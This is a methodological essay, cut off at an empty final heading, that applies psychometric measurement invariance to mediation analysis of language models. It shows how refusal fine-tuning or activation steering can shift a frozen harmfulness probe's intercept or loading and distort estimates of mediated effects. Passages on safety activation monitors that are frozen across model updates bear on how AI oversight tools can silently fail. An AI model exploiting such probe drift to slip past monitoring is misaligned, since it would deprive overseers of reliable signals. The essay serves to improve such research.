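# Measurement non-invariance of mediator proxies between treated and untreated neural networks

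## Mediators, probes, and measuring the same thing in two networks

Measurement non-invariance means that an instrument gives systematically different readings in two groups even when the quantity it measures is the same in both. Psychologists developed the idea for questionnaires and tests, but it also applies to research on neural networks. Researchers often explain a change in a network's behaviour by saying that further training changed an internal state, which then changed the behaviour. They do not observe this state directly, so they measure it with a proxy. If the training also changes how the proxy relates to the state, the explanation can be wrong even when every calculation is correct.

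If a developer fine-tunes a chat model, continuing its training on a small new set of harmful requests paired with refusals, the model may then refuse more often because it now represents the requests as more harmful. Or it may represent harm just as before but refuse at a lower level of harm.

These are different possibilities. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied three open chat models at two points in the input: the last token of the user's request (a token is a word or a piece of one) and the last of the formatting tokens that follow it. At the first point, the internal states grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, and at the second, mainly by whether the network went on to refuse. The researchers then added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the internal state in the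 "harmful" direction tended to change the answer from no to yes, while pushing it in the "refusal" direction left the answer at no.

Zhao and colleagues also fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, the reverse of the treatment here, and found little change in how the networks represented harm. If refusals can fall without much change in represented harm, they can presumably rise without much change in it too. But the study measured represented harm from the internal states of the altered networks, so the finding depends on that measurement meaning the same thing before and after fine-tuning.

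### The two paths from treatment to outcome

In the language of mediation analysis, the refusal fine-tuning is the treatment T, coded 1 for the treated network and 0 for the untreated one. The mediator M is how harmful the network represents a request to be, and the outcome Y is whether it refuses. Each observation is one prompt run through one of the two networks. Agler and De Boeck (2017), in *On the Interpretation and Use of Mediation*, set out the usual pair of regressions, which in this notation are

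M = i + aT + e₁

Y = j + c′T + bM + e₂

Here i and j are constants, and e₁ and e₂ are residuals. The coefficient a is the change in the mediator that the treatment produces, and b is the change in the outcome per unit of the mediator within either network. Substituting the first equation into the second gives a total effect of c = c′ + ab. The product ab is the mediated (or indirect) effect, which passes through represented harm, and the remainder, c′, is the direct effect.

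Suppose M is scaled so that, in the untreated network, it averages 0 on harmless prompts and 1 on harmful prompts. Suppose also that the untreated network refuses 60% of a set of harmful prompts and the treated network refuses 90%, so c = 0.30. If fine-tuning raises M on these prompts by 0.5 (a = 0.5), and each unit of M adds 0.4 to the probability of refusal, then the mediated effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 and the direct effect is the remaining 0.10. Represented harm would then account for two thirds of the extra refusals. This linear calculation is only an approximation, because refusal is a yes-or-no outcome. If a were zero, the whole 0.30 would be direct, and the researcher's first explanation would be false.

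Interpreting ab causally requires more than fitting two regressions. *Evaluating Response Shift in Statistical Mediation Analysis* (Georgeson, Valente and Gonzalez, 2021) lists the assumptions, including that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, and that the mediator's measure works consistently across respondents and over time. Confounding can be a problem with prompts because the word "kill", for example, may raise represented harm and separately raise refusals. Since every prompt also runs through the untreated network, a researcher can at least include those readings in the regressions, much as a clinical trial uses a pretest, but consistent measurement is harder to ensure.

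### Reading a state that nobody observes

What a researcher can record is activations, the numbers a network computes on the way from input to output. A transformer, the standard architecture for language models, keeps a running vector for each token, and every layer adds something to it:

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + Attnˡ + MLPˡ

Each layer takes a token's vector from the previous layer and adds the output of an attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small feed-forward network. This running sum is the residual stream. In Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model, it has 4,096 numbers per token.

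A linear probe turns that vector into one score. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trains probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts written so that alarming words occur in both classes: "How can I kill a Python process?" stands against "How can I kill a person?" A logistic regression finds a weight vector w and an offset b₀ that separate the two classes, and from then on the score of any prompt is

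P = w·h + b₀

(The subscript distinguishes the offset from the path coefficient b.) The dot product depends only on the component of h along w, so changes in h perpendicular to w do not affect the score. Zhao and colleagues find a direction more simply, by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones.

Other proxies come from feature detectors. The best known is the sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that learns to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. *From Weights to Features* (Ning, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which an encoder computes a value for each dictionary entry and sets it to zero if it falls below a threshold. A decoder then multiplies each remaining value by its entry's direction and adds up the results. The dictionary has more entries than the activation has coordinates,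 and researchers hope that each entry responds to a single concept, since individual neurons often respond to several unrelated ones. If a researcher finds an entry that is active on harmful requests, they can use its value as P.

Researchers usually fit both kinds of proxy on the untreated network, mostly for practical reasons. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, note that a new model may require fresh labelled activations, a new choice of layer and another round of fitting and validation. Training a sparse autoencoder takes much more work than fitting a probe, so there is a stronger reason to reuse one from a public collection such as *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which covers several models in the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families. Safety monitoring is another reason. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model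 Updates?*, describes probes that are trained on a base model and then kept frozen while the deployed model is fine-tuned further. Duan calls the assumption that the underlying representation will stay the same an "implicit contract".

A more principled argument for freezing is that a refit probe has its own weights and offset, so a score of 2 from it and a score of 2 from the original may not represent the same amount of what is being measured. Ning and colleagues keep their autoencoder frozen throughout training to serve as "a fixed coordinate system" for measuring change. This is sensible, but it only guarantees that the autoencoder, which is the researcher's half of the instrument, stays the same.

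### The measurement model

Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, has a standard equation for the relation between a score and the thing it measures:

P = τ + λM + ε

The intercept τ (tau) is the expected score when the mediator is zero. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the score changes when the mediator changes by one unit, and ε covers everything else that affects the score. Georgeson and colleagues write this equation for a questionnaire, where M is a person's true level of some trait and each item has its own intercept and loading. In the refusal case, the prompts are the persons, the probes are the items, and the two networks are the groups. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) uses the same equation, but with the language model as the person and the questions of a personality test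 as the items. When prompts are the persons, the same "people" appear in both groups, so the comparison is closer to a before-and-after study than to a study of men and women.

It may not be obvious where τ and λ come from, given that a probe consists only of w and b₀. Suppose that a network represents harmfulness along some direction d, so that the activation on a prompt is h = h₀ + Md + r, where h₀ is the typical activation on a harmless prompt and r is whatever else the prompt contributes. Putting this into the probe's formula gives

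P = (w·h₀ + b₀) + (w·d)M + w·r

The intercept is therefore w·h₀ + b₀, the loading is w·d, and the error is w·r. Freezing the probe fixes w and b₀, but fine-tuning can still change h₀ and d, which are properties of the network.

There is some reason to expect refusal training to change how a network represents harm. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three ways of training models to refuse, across three model families, and found that the method as well as the data changed how the networks compute refusal. Training on chains of reasoning that justify a safety decision produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in all three families. This does not prove that the representation of harm also changed. But a researcher who compares two refusal treatments using one frozen probe, and finds a larger mediated effect for one of them, cannot rule out that the difference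 arises because the probe measures harm differently in that network.

### Invariance and its levels

The condition that a frozen probe would have to meet has a formal statement in Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, which credits the definition to an earlier paper by Gideon Mellenbergh. In the present notation, the proxy is measurement invariant if

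F(P | M, T) = F(P | M)

for all values of P, M and T, where F is the distribution function. Wu, Li and Zumbo put it in words: the probability of an observed score, given the true level and the group, equals its probability given the true level alone. For someone who already knows how harmful a network represents a prompt to be, learning which network it was would not improve a prediction of the probe's score. Meredith proves that this is the same as P and T being independent once M is fixed. The definition does not ask for equal scores. The treated network could score higher on every prompt and the probe would still be invariant, provided that M had risen by the corresponding amount.

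Equality of whole distributions is a strict requirement, and psychometricians usually check weaker conditions in order, each presupposing the one before. To illustrate each condition, suppose the frozen probe has an intercept of −2 and a loading of 4 in the untreated network, so a typical harmless prompt scores −2 and a typical harmful one scores 2.

Configural invariance requires the same factor structure in both networks, meaning the same number of underlying factors, with the same items depending on the same factors. It fails if, for example, the probe's score depended only on represented harm before fine-tuning but also depends on readiness to refuse afterward. Two prompts with the same M would then get different scores if the treated network were about to refuse only one of them. This is a particular problem for mediation analysis because the proxy for the mediator now partly measures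 the outcome, so part of the direct effect can be mistaken for a mediated effect.

Metric invariance requires equal loadings. If the loading rises from 4 to 5, a typical harmful prompt scores 3 instead of 2 although its M has not changed, while a typical harmless prompt still scores −2. A four-point gap between two prompts then corresponds to 0.8 units of represented harm instead of 1.

Scalar invariance also requires equal intercepts. If the loading stays at 4 but the intercept rises from −2 to −1, every prompt scores one point higher, including requests for bread recipes. A researcher who converted scores to M with the old intercept would report that M had risen by 0.25 although it had not changed, and would overstate a by that amount. On harmful prompts alone, this looks the same as the change in loading, because the typical score goes from 2 to 3 in both cases. A researcher who has included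 harmless prompts can use them to tell the two changes apart, if it is safe to assume that M stayed at zero on those prompts.

Meredith calls the scalar level strong factorial invariance. Its central requirement is that all differences between group means pass through the common factor (here, represented harm). A strict version also requires equal error variances, which Georgeson and colleagues ask for when researchers compare raw sum scores between groups.

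Monitoring requires less than scalar invariance. It relies on what Tsatsos calls the preserved-representation assumption, that a model's successor represents harmfulness similarly enough for the old classifier to still separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. A probe can meet this condition and fail scalar invariance, because adding a point to every score in the treated network leaves the ranking of the prompts unchanged. The usual measure of a probe's quality, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one, so the added point doesn't affect it. A high AUROC in the treated network is therefore evidence that the probe still detects harmful prompts, but it doesn't justify an estimate of *a*.

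Invariance also doesn't show that a probe measures the right thing. Tsatsos's probes flagged between 29% and 42% of a separate set of benign but harmful-sounding prompts as unsafe, so they respond partly to how harmful a prompt sounds. A probe that does this to the same degree in both networks may well be invariant, and the researcher will then get a consistent estimate of an effect that runs partly through a different mediator.

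### Response shift in human trials

Clinical and educational researchers have run into the same problem with people. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues of a programme meant to reduce dogmatism. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, but in interviews they said the programme was beneficial. Howard proposed that the programme had changed their internal standard of what counts as dogmatic.

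Georgeson and colleagues give a case with the same structure as the refusal example. Patients receive mindfulness therapy, which is supposed to reduce their cravings for alcohol and drugs by raising their self-awareness, the mediator. One questionnaire item reads "I am easily distracted". Before the therapy, a patient whose phone distracts them about once a day answers 5, "very often or always true". During the therapy, the patient learns that other people lose track of what they are doing far more often, and comes to think a 5 means about once an hour. They now answer 2, so their score on the mediator improves by three points, even though the phone still distracts them about once a day.

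Psychologists call this recalibration, one of three kinds of response shift researchers commonly distinguish. Each kind corresponds to a level of invariance. The table's configural and metric examples come from a 2019 study of psychiatric outpatients by Carlier and colleagues, which Georgeson and colleagues summarise.

| Level that fails | What differs | Kind of response shift | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
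| Configural | Which items belong to which factor | Reconceptualization: the construct itself takes on a new meaning | After treatment, items on suicidal thoughts and hopelessness split off from the other mood items and formed a factor of their own |
| Metric | Loadings | Reprioritization: some components come to matter more | After treatment, items on poor concentration and on trembling had higher loadings |
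| Scalar | Intercepts | Recalibration: the internal standard moves | The same daily distraction earns a 5 before therapy and a 2 after it |

The matching also works for answers in ordered categories. *Longitudinal Internal Validity of the Quality of Life after Brain Injury* applies it to such a scale, matching the thresholds between neighbouring answers instead of intercepts. A monitor that converts a probe's score into a yes-or-no flag also depends on a threshold, so a change in the probe's intercept moves prompts across it.

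Networks have no standards to revise or values to reorder, so whether the parallel is more than a figure of speech depends on how response shift is defined. The psychological accounts are themselves in dispute. *Implications of the syntheses on definition, theory, and methods*, by the Response Shift – in Sync Working Group, discusses whether the three kinds of response shift are reasons why meaning changes or ways in which it changes. Vanier and colleagues avoid most of these difficulties by proposing that response shift occurs whenever change in the construct does not fully explain the observed change in the measure. This definition does not require a mind, so a frozen probe can satisfy it as easily as a questionnaire can.

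### Why randomisation does not protect the proxy

With neural networks, researchers can do better than random assignment by starting the treated and untreated networks as identical copies and running the same prompts through both. Any difference between the networks must then be an effect of the treatment, but that includes any change in how the proxy measures the mediator.

Georgeson and colleagues argue that in trials, random assignment should make the groups roughly equal at the start, so a questionnaire is unlikely to work differently in the two groups at pretest. It may do so after treatment, because only the treated group learns what the therapy teaches about distraction. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* reports that, in a clinical trial comparing antidepressants with psychotherapy in 155 patients, recalibration made patients look more depressed after treatment than they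 were. The recalibration was stronger among those who had received psychotherapy. A study of 320 adolescents found recalibration in the opposite direction, so it is risky to assume the direction in advance.

In studies of people, a measure can also drift because time passes, but if it drifts equally in both groups, the comparison between them is still valid. An untreated network has fixed weights, so it does not change while its copy trains. If a frozen probe works differently in the two networks, only the treatment can have caused the difference.

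Write μ₀ and μ₁ for the average level of the mediator in the untreated and treated networks, and number the intercepts and loadings the same way. The expected difference in the proxy is

E(P | T = 1) − E(P | T = 0) = (τ₁ − τ₀) + (λ₁μ₁ − λ₀μ₀)

Randomisation makes the left-hand side a fair estimate of the treatment's effect on the score, but it doesn't show how much each term on the right-hand side contributes. With equal loadings, the expression reduces to (τ₁ − τ₀) + λa. A researcher who divides the observed difference by λ and treats the result as the value of a has counted the change in intercept as a change in the mediator. Running more prompts, or repeating the fine-tuning on more copies of the network, makes the estimate of the sum more precise but doesn't separate its terms.

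## How a changed probe distorts the estimate of a mediated effect

The difference between the two networks' average scores is a sum, and adding and subtracting λ₀μ₁ rearranges it so that the part a researcher wants stands by itself:

E(P | T = 1) − E(P | T = 0) = λ₀(μ₁ − μ₀) + (τ₁ − τ₀) + (λ₁ − λ₀)μ₁

The true change, λ₀(μ₁ − μ₀), is how far the mediator moves, in points on the untreated network's scale. The level shift, τ₁ − τ₀, is the amount by which every prompt's score rises or falls in the treated network, whatever its M. The changed sensitivity, (λ₁ − λ₀)μ₁, arises when the score rises more or less steeply with M in the treated network than in the untreated one.

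In the refusal example, fine-tuning raises represented harm on the harmful prompts from 1 to 1.5, and the frozen probe starts with an intercept of −2 and a loading of 4. If the probe were invariant, the average score would rise from 2 to 4. Suppose instead that fine-tuning also raises the intercept to −1 and the loading to 5. The average score in the treated network is then −1 + 5 × 1.5 = 6.5, a rise of 4.5 points. Of this rise, 2 points come from the true change in represented harm, 1 from the higher intercept and 1.5 from the higher loading. A researcher who divides 4.5 by the old loading gets a = 1.125, more than twice the correct value of 0.5.

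How the error divides between level shift and changed sensitivity depends on where M has its zero. So far, the zero has been the untreated network's average harmless prompt. If it were the average harmful prompt instead, the same change in the probe would count as 2 points of level shift and 0.5 of changed sensitivity. The true change is 2 points either way, so the choice of zero affects how the error is described but not its size.

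### A level shift moves effect from one path to the other

The simplest case has a loading of 1 in both networks, no noise, and an intercept of 0 in the untreated network. Writing Δτ for τ₁ − τ₀, the proxy is P = M + ΔτT. The researcher fits the usual two regressions with P in place of M. Regressing P on T gives a + Δτ. For the outcome regression, substitute P − ΔτT for M:

Y = j + c′T + b(P − ΔτT) + e₂ = j + (c′ − bΔτ)T + bP + e₂

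The coefficient on P is still b. Because the regression includes T, it estimates b by comparing prompts within the same network, and adding a constant to every score in one network leaves those comparisons alone. The error ends up in the other two coefficients:

estimated mediated effect = b(a + Δτ)

estimated direct effect = c′ − bΔτ

These add up to c′ + ab, which is the correct total. The researcher can get this total from the two refusal rates without using a probe, so checking it against the data will never reveal the problem.

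Suppose that the treatment leaves the mediator unchanged (a = 0), that b = 0.5, and that the probe's level rises by 0.4. The estimated mediated effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, although nothing passes through the mediator. What the researcher concludes from this depends on the direct effect and on the sign of the shift, as these cases with b = 0.5 illustrate:

| True change in M | Level shift | True mediated and direct effects | Estimated mediated and direct effects |
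|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 and 0.2 | 0.2 and 0 |
| 0 | +0.4 | 0 and 0 | 0.2 and −0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.2 and 0 | 0 and 0.2 |
| 0.4 | −0.8 | 0.2 and 0 | −0.2 and 0.4 |

In the top row, a treatment that works entirely by other routes appears to work entirely through the mediator. In the second row, the treatment has no effect of any kind on the outcome, but two processes seem to cancel each other. Researchers may be most tempted to over-interpret this result, because opposing mechanisms make a more interesting paper than a null result. In the bottom two rows, a real mediated effect disappears or changes sign in the estimate.

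If the loading is λ in both networks, rather than 1, regressing P on T gives a slope of λa + Δτ, and the slope of Y on P is b/λ. Their product is b(a + Δτ/λ), so the error is bΔτ/λ, which depends on the size of the shift relative to the loading. Multiplying the probe's weights and offset by ten would multiply both Δτ and λ by ten and leave the error unchanged.

Suppose that only the refusal probe's intercept changes, rising by one point. Because the probe's loading is 4, the estimated mediated effect is then 0.4 × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.30, and the estimated direct effect is 0.10 − 0.10 = 0. The researcher would report that represented harm accounts for all of the extra refusals, when it actually accounts for two thirds of them. A shift of one point, which is a quarter of the gap between a typical harmless and a typical harmful prompt, is enough to produce this error.

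### What random noise adds

Real probes are also noisy, so the proxy becomes P = M + ΔτT + ε, where ε averages zero and is unrelated to everything else. Noise of this kind averages out when the researcher compares the two networks' mean scores, so it doesn't bias the estimate of *a*. It does weaken the b path. Let κ (kappa) be the share of the proxy's variance within a network that comes from the mediator:

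κ = Var(M) / (Var(M) + Var(ε))

The slope of Y on P within a network is the covariance of Y and P divided by the variance of P. Noise in P increases the variance but not the covariance, so the slope is κb instead of b. The estimated mediated effect is therefore κb(a + Δτ), and the estimated direct effect is the rest of the total effect.

With no level shift and κ = 0.7, the refusal researcher would estimate a mediated effect of 0.14 instead of 0.20 and a direct effect of 0.16 instead of 0.10. Represented harm would seem to explain a little under half of the extra refusals. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis*, which uses genetic variants to study mediation, also reports simulations in which ordinary noise in the mediator leads conventional methods to underestimate the mediated effect. In *Estimation of natural indirect effects robust to unmeasured confounding*, Fulcher, Shi and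 Tchetgen Tchetgen (2018) simulated data with an unmeasured confounder, which made the standard regression estimate of the mediated effect 38% too low on average. Adding noise to the mediator made it 55% too low.

A known remedy is to divide the estimated mediated effect by κ, then subtract the result from the total effect to get the direct effect. *Time-dependent mediators in survival analysis* (2020) tentatively adapts this remedy from formulas in a textbook by the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele. In the refusal example, it gives a mediated effect of 0.14 / 0.7 = 0.20 and a direct effect of 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, both of which are correct.

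However, the remedy only restores b. Take the earlier case where a = 0, b = 0.5 and Δτ = 0.4, with κ = 0.7. The uncorrected estimate is 0.14, the corrected one is 0.20, and the true effect is zero. Noise had shrunk a spurious effect, and the correction restores it to full size. The two errors can even cancel. If a = 0.4, Δτ = 0.1 and κ = 0.8, then κ(a + Δτ) is exactly 0.4, so the uncorrected estimate happens to be right and the correction makes it 25% too high. A possible level shift therefore invalidates the common argument that measurement error is conservative because the true effect is probably larger than the estimate.

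κ is also somewhat difficult to estimate for a probe. Questionnaire researchers sometimes give the same people the same items twice and see how well the answers agree. Running a prompt through a fixed network twice produces essentially the same activations and hence the same score, so this method would suggest that κ is 1. But the probe's error is w·r, the contribution of everything about the prompt other than its represented harm. This error varies between prompts but not between runs, so re-running the same prompt cannot reveal it.

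### Why the standard corrections do not cover this error

The literature on measurement error in mediators is fairly small. VanderWeele, Valeri and Ogburn (2012), in *The role of measurement error and misclassification in mediation analysis*, noted that the subject had been neglected while confounding had received attention, and *Practical challenges in mediation analysis*, a more recent guide for applied researchers, draws the same contrast. Most of this work concerns non-differential error, which has the same distribution at a given level of the mediator whatever the treatment and the outcome. Error is differential when that distribution depends on the treatment or the outcome.

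The papers are quite open about this condition. Valeri, Lin and VanderWeele (2014), in *Mediation analysis when a continuous mediator is measured with error*, study the bias from "classical, non-differential measurement error". Fulcher and colleagues write the proxy as the mediator plus an error with a mean of zero, and require that error to be independent of the treatment, the outcome, the mediator and all confounders, measured or not. Kwon and Roth (2026), in *Testing Mechanisms*, ask that "the measurement error is independent of the other variables in the model" once the true mediator is known. In the present notation, their condition is

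P ⊥ (Y, T) | M

where ⊥ means "is independent of". The part of this that concerns T is Meredith's definition of measurement invariance. A researcher who applies one of these corrections to a frozen probe has therefore assumed that the probe is invariant, perhaps without having come across the term.

A level shift violates the condition. The probe's total error is P − M = ΔτT + ε, which averages zero in the untreated network and Δτ in the treated one, so anyone who knows which network produced a score can predict part of its error.

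Kwon and Roth give a correction for mediators that take a limited number of values. Their example is employment, which a survey measures with noise. The researcher may have separate data comparing survey answers with administrative records, which give a matrix L of the probabilities of each reported value given each true value. If p is the vector of true joint probabilities and p̃ the vector of observed ones, then p̃ = Lp, and the researcher can recover p = L⁻¹p̃ if L is invertible.

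The same method would work for a probe that flags prompts if one matrix of error rates were correct for both networks. Suppose that each network represents half of a set of prompts as harmful. In the untreated network, the probe flags 90% of these and 10% of the others, so it flags 50% of the set. Fine-tuning raises the probe's scores, so in the treated network it flags 96% and 25% respectively, or 60.5% of the set. Using the untreated network's error rates, the researcher calculates that the treated network represents (0.605 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 63%, of the prompts as harmful. The mediator has not changed, but the corrected estimate is 13 percentage points higher, a larger error than the 10.5-point rise in the raw flag rate. A separate matrix for the treated network would solve the problem, but to fill it in, the researcher would have to know which prompts that network represents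 as harmful, which is what the probe was supposed to find out.

Fulcher and colleagues propose a method that needs no separate data. It estimates *b* from how the treatment changes the spread of the mediator, using each observation's deviation from its own group's average. A constant shift cancels out of those deviations, so neither the noise nor the shift distorts this estimate of *b*. But *a* still comes from an ordinary regression of the proxy on the treatment. They point out that this regression remains valid under the measurement error they assume. With a shifted probe, however, it returns *a* + Δτ, so the estimated mediated effect is again *b*(*a* + Δτ). If fine-tuning also makes the probe noisier, the estimate of *b* is wrong too, because the method counts the extra noise as extra spread in the mediator.

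### How large the error is in simulated trials

The algebra gives the average error but not how often a researcher would reach the wrong conclusion, which also depends on the sample size. Georgeson and colleagues examined this for human trials in 2021 by simulating data with known true effects. Each simulated trial had 650 people, half of them treated, and measured the mediator before and after treatment as the sum of six questionnaire items. The loadings were the same in both groups and added up to 4.1. The treatment raised the mediator by 0.285, and the mediator's effect on the outcome was 0.145 per unit, both small by the field's conventions.

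To introduce recalibration, they changed the post-treatment intercepts of two of the six items in the treated group by 0.22 and 0.24. They then analysed 1,000 simulated trials per condition with raw sum scores, ignoring the shift as most researchers who use questionnaires would.

| True mediated effect | Shift in two items | Trials with a significant mediated effect | Average error in the estimate of *a* |
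|---|---|---|---|
| Present | None | 78.7% | Negligible |
| Present | Up | 93.8% | 39% too high |
| Present | Down | 40.7% | 39% too low |
| Absent | None | 3.7% | Negligible |
| Absent | Up | 19.0% | 1.19 standard deviations too high |
| Absent | Down | 20.6% | 1.19 standard deviations too low |

(The standard deviation in the last two rows is that of the estimate itself across the simulated trials, because a percentage error makes no sense when the true value is zero.)

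The decomposition predicts the 39% almost exactly. On the scale of the sum score, the true change is 4.1 × 0.285 = 1.17 points, and the level shift is 0.22 + 0.24 = 0.46 points. The relative error in *a* should therefore be

0.46 / (0.285 × 4.1) = 0.39

and the simulation gave 0.394. The estimate of the b path was off by less than 1%, which also fits the algebra. When the shift went in the same direction as the true effect, power rose from 79% to 94%, but this is no benefit: the additional significant results come from a mediated effect that is too large, and Georgeson and colleagues warn that researchers would go on to plan later studies around the inflated figure. A shift in the opposite direction cut power nearly in half. Researchers might then abandon a mediator that works, or spend money on intensifying a treatment that had already changed it.

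With no true effect, about one trial in five produced a false positive. The rate is likely to be higher in research on language models, where it is easy to run thousands of prompts, because more data shrinks the standard deviation of the estimate but not the shift. With four times as many people, the same shift would put the average estimate 2.4 standard deviations from zero, and the apparent change in the mediator would be significant about two thirds of the time. In a large enough sample, even a trivial shift would appear as a highly significant mediated effect.

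A single probe also lacks the protection that a questionnaire gets from its unaffected items. In the simulation, four of the six items still worked properly and diluted the error from the other two. If all six had shifted by 0.23, the total shift would have been 1.38 points and the estimate of *a* would have been 118% too high. A researcher with one frozen probe is in this position, because the probe is the whole instrument. How far fine-tuning shifts probes has to be measured, but the simulation suggests that shifts well short of the true change are enough to matter.

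Georgeson and colleagues also simulated a drift in the intercepts that affected both groups equally, and it did not distort the mediated effect. An untreated network cannot share a shift that training causes in the treated one. This is a reason to include a second comparison network that has gone through sham training, in the hope that it picks up whatever shift comes from training itself.

Georgeson, Valente and Gonzalez (2022), in *The Effect of Noninvariance on the Estimation of the Mediated Effect*, followed this up with a larger simulation that varied the size and direction of the shifts, the proportion of items affected, the number of items, the size of the true effect and the sample size. Non-invariance made both false positives and missed effects more common, again through the estimated effect of the treatment on the mediator. They also describe a harmless case, in which one item's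 intercept rises by 0.1 and another's falls by 0.1, leaving the sum and the estimate of *a* unchanged. Averaging several probes could help in the same way if their shifts were unrelated. But the probes would all use the same fine-tuned activations, so relying on the shifts to cancel would be risky.

### When the loadings differ as well

Those simulations held the loadings equal. Guenole and Brown (2014), in *The consequences of ignoring measurement invariance for path coefficients*, studied what happens when loadings differ between groups and the researcher ignores the difference. They simulated two groups of 1,000 people answering six items, each with three possible answers. In one group, they halved the loadings of up to three items, lowered the thresholds between neighbouring answers, or did both. They fitted models that forced the items to work identically in the two groups. One of these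 models had a predictor, a mediator and an outcome within each group, with the altered items measuring the mediator.

With three loadings halved, the estimated path into the mediator was 19% too low in the affected group, and the estimated path from the mediator to the outcome was 23% too high. When the thresholds differed too, the errors grew to −31% and +45%, and the 95% confidence interval for the path into the mediator contained the true value in only 49% of runs. The other group's estimates were also off, by 12% to 14%, because the model used a single set of loadings for both groups. Letting the faulty items differ between the groups reduced the errors to acceptable levels.

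The errors in the two paths almost cancel in the mediated effect. In the affected group, the product of the paths is 0.81 × 1.23 = 1.00 times its correct value, and with the thresholds included it is 0.69 × 1.45 = 1.00 times. Weaker loadings make the mediator appear to vary less than it does, which amounts to measuring it in larger units. The path into the mediator therefore shrinks by about the same factor as the path out of it grows.

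This result does not carry over to a treated network. In the simulation, the predictor varied within each group, so both paths used the same distorted unit. When the treatment defines the groups, *a* is the difference between two averages measured in different units, and the units no longer cancel.

Suppose the refusal probe's intercept stays at −2 and its loading rises from 4 to 5. Represented harm averages 1 on the harmful prompts in both networks, so the true mediated effect is zero, but the average score rises from 2 to 3. With b = 0.4, a one-point higher score corresponds to a refusal probability that is 0.10 higher in the untreated network and 0.08 higher in the treated one. If M varies equally in both networks and there is no noise, a regression with a single slope for both networks estimates that slope at about 0.088. Multiplying it by the one-point rise in the average score gives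 an estimated mediated effect of about 0.09, nearly as large as the error of 0.10 that a one-point level shift causes.

Changed thresholds seemed less serious. On their own, they biased the paths in the affected group by 10% or less. But Guenole and Brown consider it safe to ignore them only when the research is not about the averages of the latent variables. The effect of a treatment on a mediator is a difference between two such averages, so ignoring changed thresholds is not safe when estimating that effect.

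If a researcher lets the slope differ between the networks instead of assuming a single one, the estimates will be 0.10 in the untreated network and 0.08 in the fine-tuned one, even though b is 0.4 in both. The estimates differ only because a point on the probe's scale corresponds to a quarter of a unit of represented harm in the untreated network and a fifth of a unit in the fine-tuned one. Statisticians call a difference in slopes a treatment-by-mediator interaction, and *Clarifying the Implicit Assumptions of Two-Wave Mediation Models* notes that it implies mediated effects of different sizes in the two groups. The researcher might therefore wrongly report that fine-tuning had made refusal depend less on represented harm.

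## Shifts in the level of the score under fine-tuning and steering

Steering changes how a network behaves without changing its weights. A researcher chooses a vector v, for example the average activation on prompts the network refuses minus the average on prompts it answers. While the network runs, the researcher adds a multiple α of this vector to the residual stream at some layer. Anyone who knows v can calculate exactly what this does to a probe at that layer. If a frozen probe reads the activations just after the addition, its score becomes

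w·(h + αv) + b₀ = P + α(w·v)

The extra term does not contain h, so it is the same for every prompt. With w·v = 0.3 and α = 8, the score rises by 2.4 points whether the prompt requests a bread recipe or a bomb.

### A rise that the arithmetic guarantees

Suppose the researcher in the refusal example steers the network instead of fine-tuning it, and refusals of harmful prompts again rise from 60% to 90%. The frozen probe's score rises by exactly 2.4 points on every prompt. Dividing by the probe's loading of 4 gives *a* = 0.6, and with *b* = 0.4 the estimated mediated effect is 0.24, or four fifths of the 0.30 increase in the refusal rate. The estimate of *a* would pass any significance test because the rise does not vary across prompts.

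But the researcher could have calculated the 2.4-point rise before running any prompts, because it depends only on the probe, the vector and the strength of the steering. The rise would have been the same even if the vector had not affected the later layers, or if refusals had fallen. It is therefore not evidence that the network came to represent the prompts as more harmful.

Represented harm may still have risen. Write v = γd + u, where d is the direction along which the network represents harm and u is everything else in the vector. Since the loading λ is w·d,

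α(w·v) = λαγ + α(w·u)

The true change in the score is λαγ, which corresponds to αγ units of represented harm, and α(w·u) is a level shift. A gain of 2.4 points is consistent with γ = 0.075 and no level shift, in which case *a* is 0.6. It is equally consistent with γ = 0 and a level shift of 2.4 points, in which case none of the effect passes through the mediator and the whole effect of 0.30 is direct.

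The problem is worst when the researcher steers with the probe's own weights. *RAPTOR* (2026) fits a regularised logistic probe at each layer and uses its weight vector, scaled to length one, as the vector to add. No other vector of that length raises the probe's score more, but adding such a vector often doesn't change the model's behaviour. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) started from a probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly, and tried seven ways of choosing a steering direction from it or from related data, including using the probe's own weights. The outputs changed, but none of the seven consistently raised success on new questions. The evaluations were small.

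One reason to expect such failures is that probing and steering have different requirements. A probe has to separate two classes, so it should avoid directions along which activations vary a lot within each class, even if the class averages lie far apart there. Steering does not have this constraint, and *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) finds that the best direction for probing a concept is not the best one for steering it.

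The best layer for reading an emotion can also differ from the best layer for steering it. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) steered a model that handles text, sound and images towards joy. Adding the vector at layer 27, where a probe read the emotion best, raised the measured joy of the output by 0.02, about the same as a random vector. Adding it at layer 18 raised measured joy by 0.15. A mediation analysis of steering at layer 27, with a probe at the same layer, could combine a large estimate of *a* with a total effect near zero. If *b* is positive, the regressions would then give a positive mediated effect and a negative direct effect of about the same size.

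### Reading the probe at a later layer

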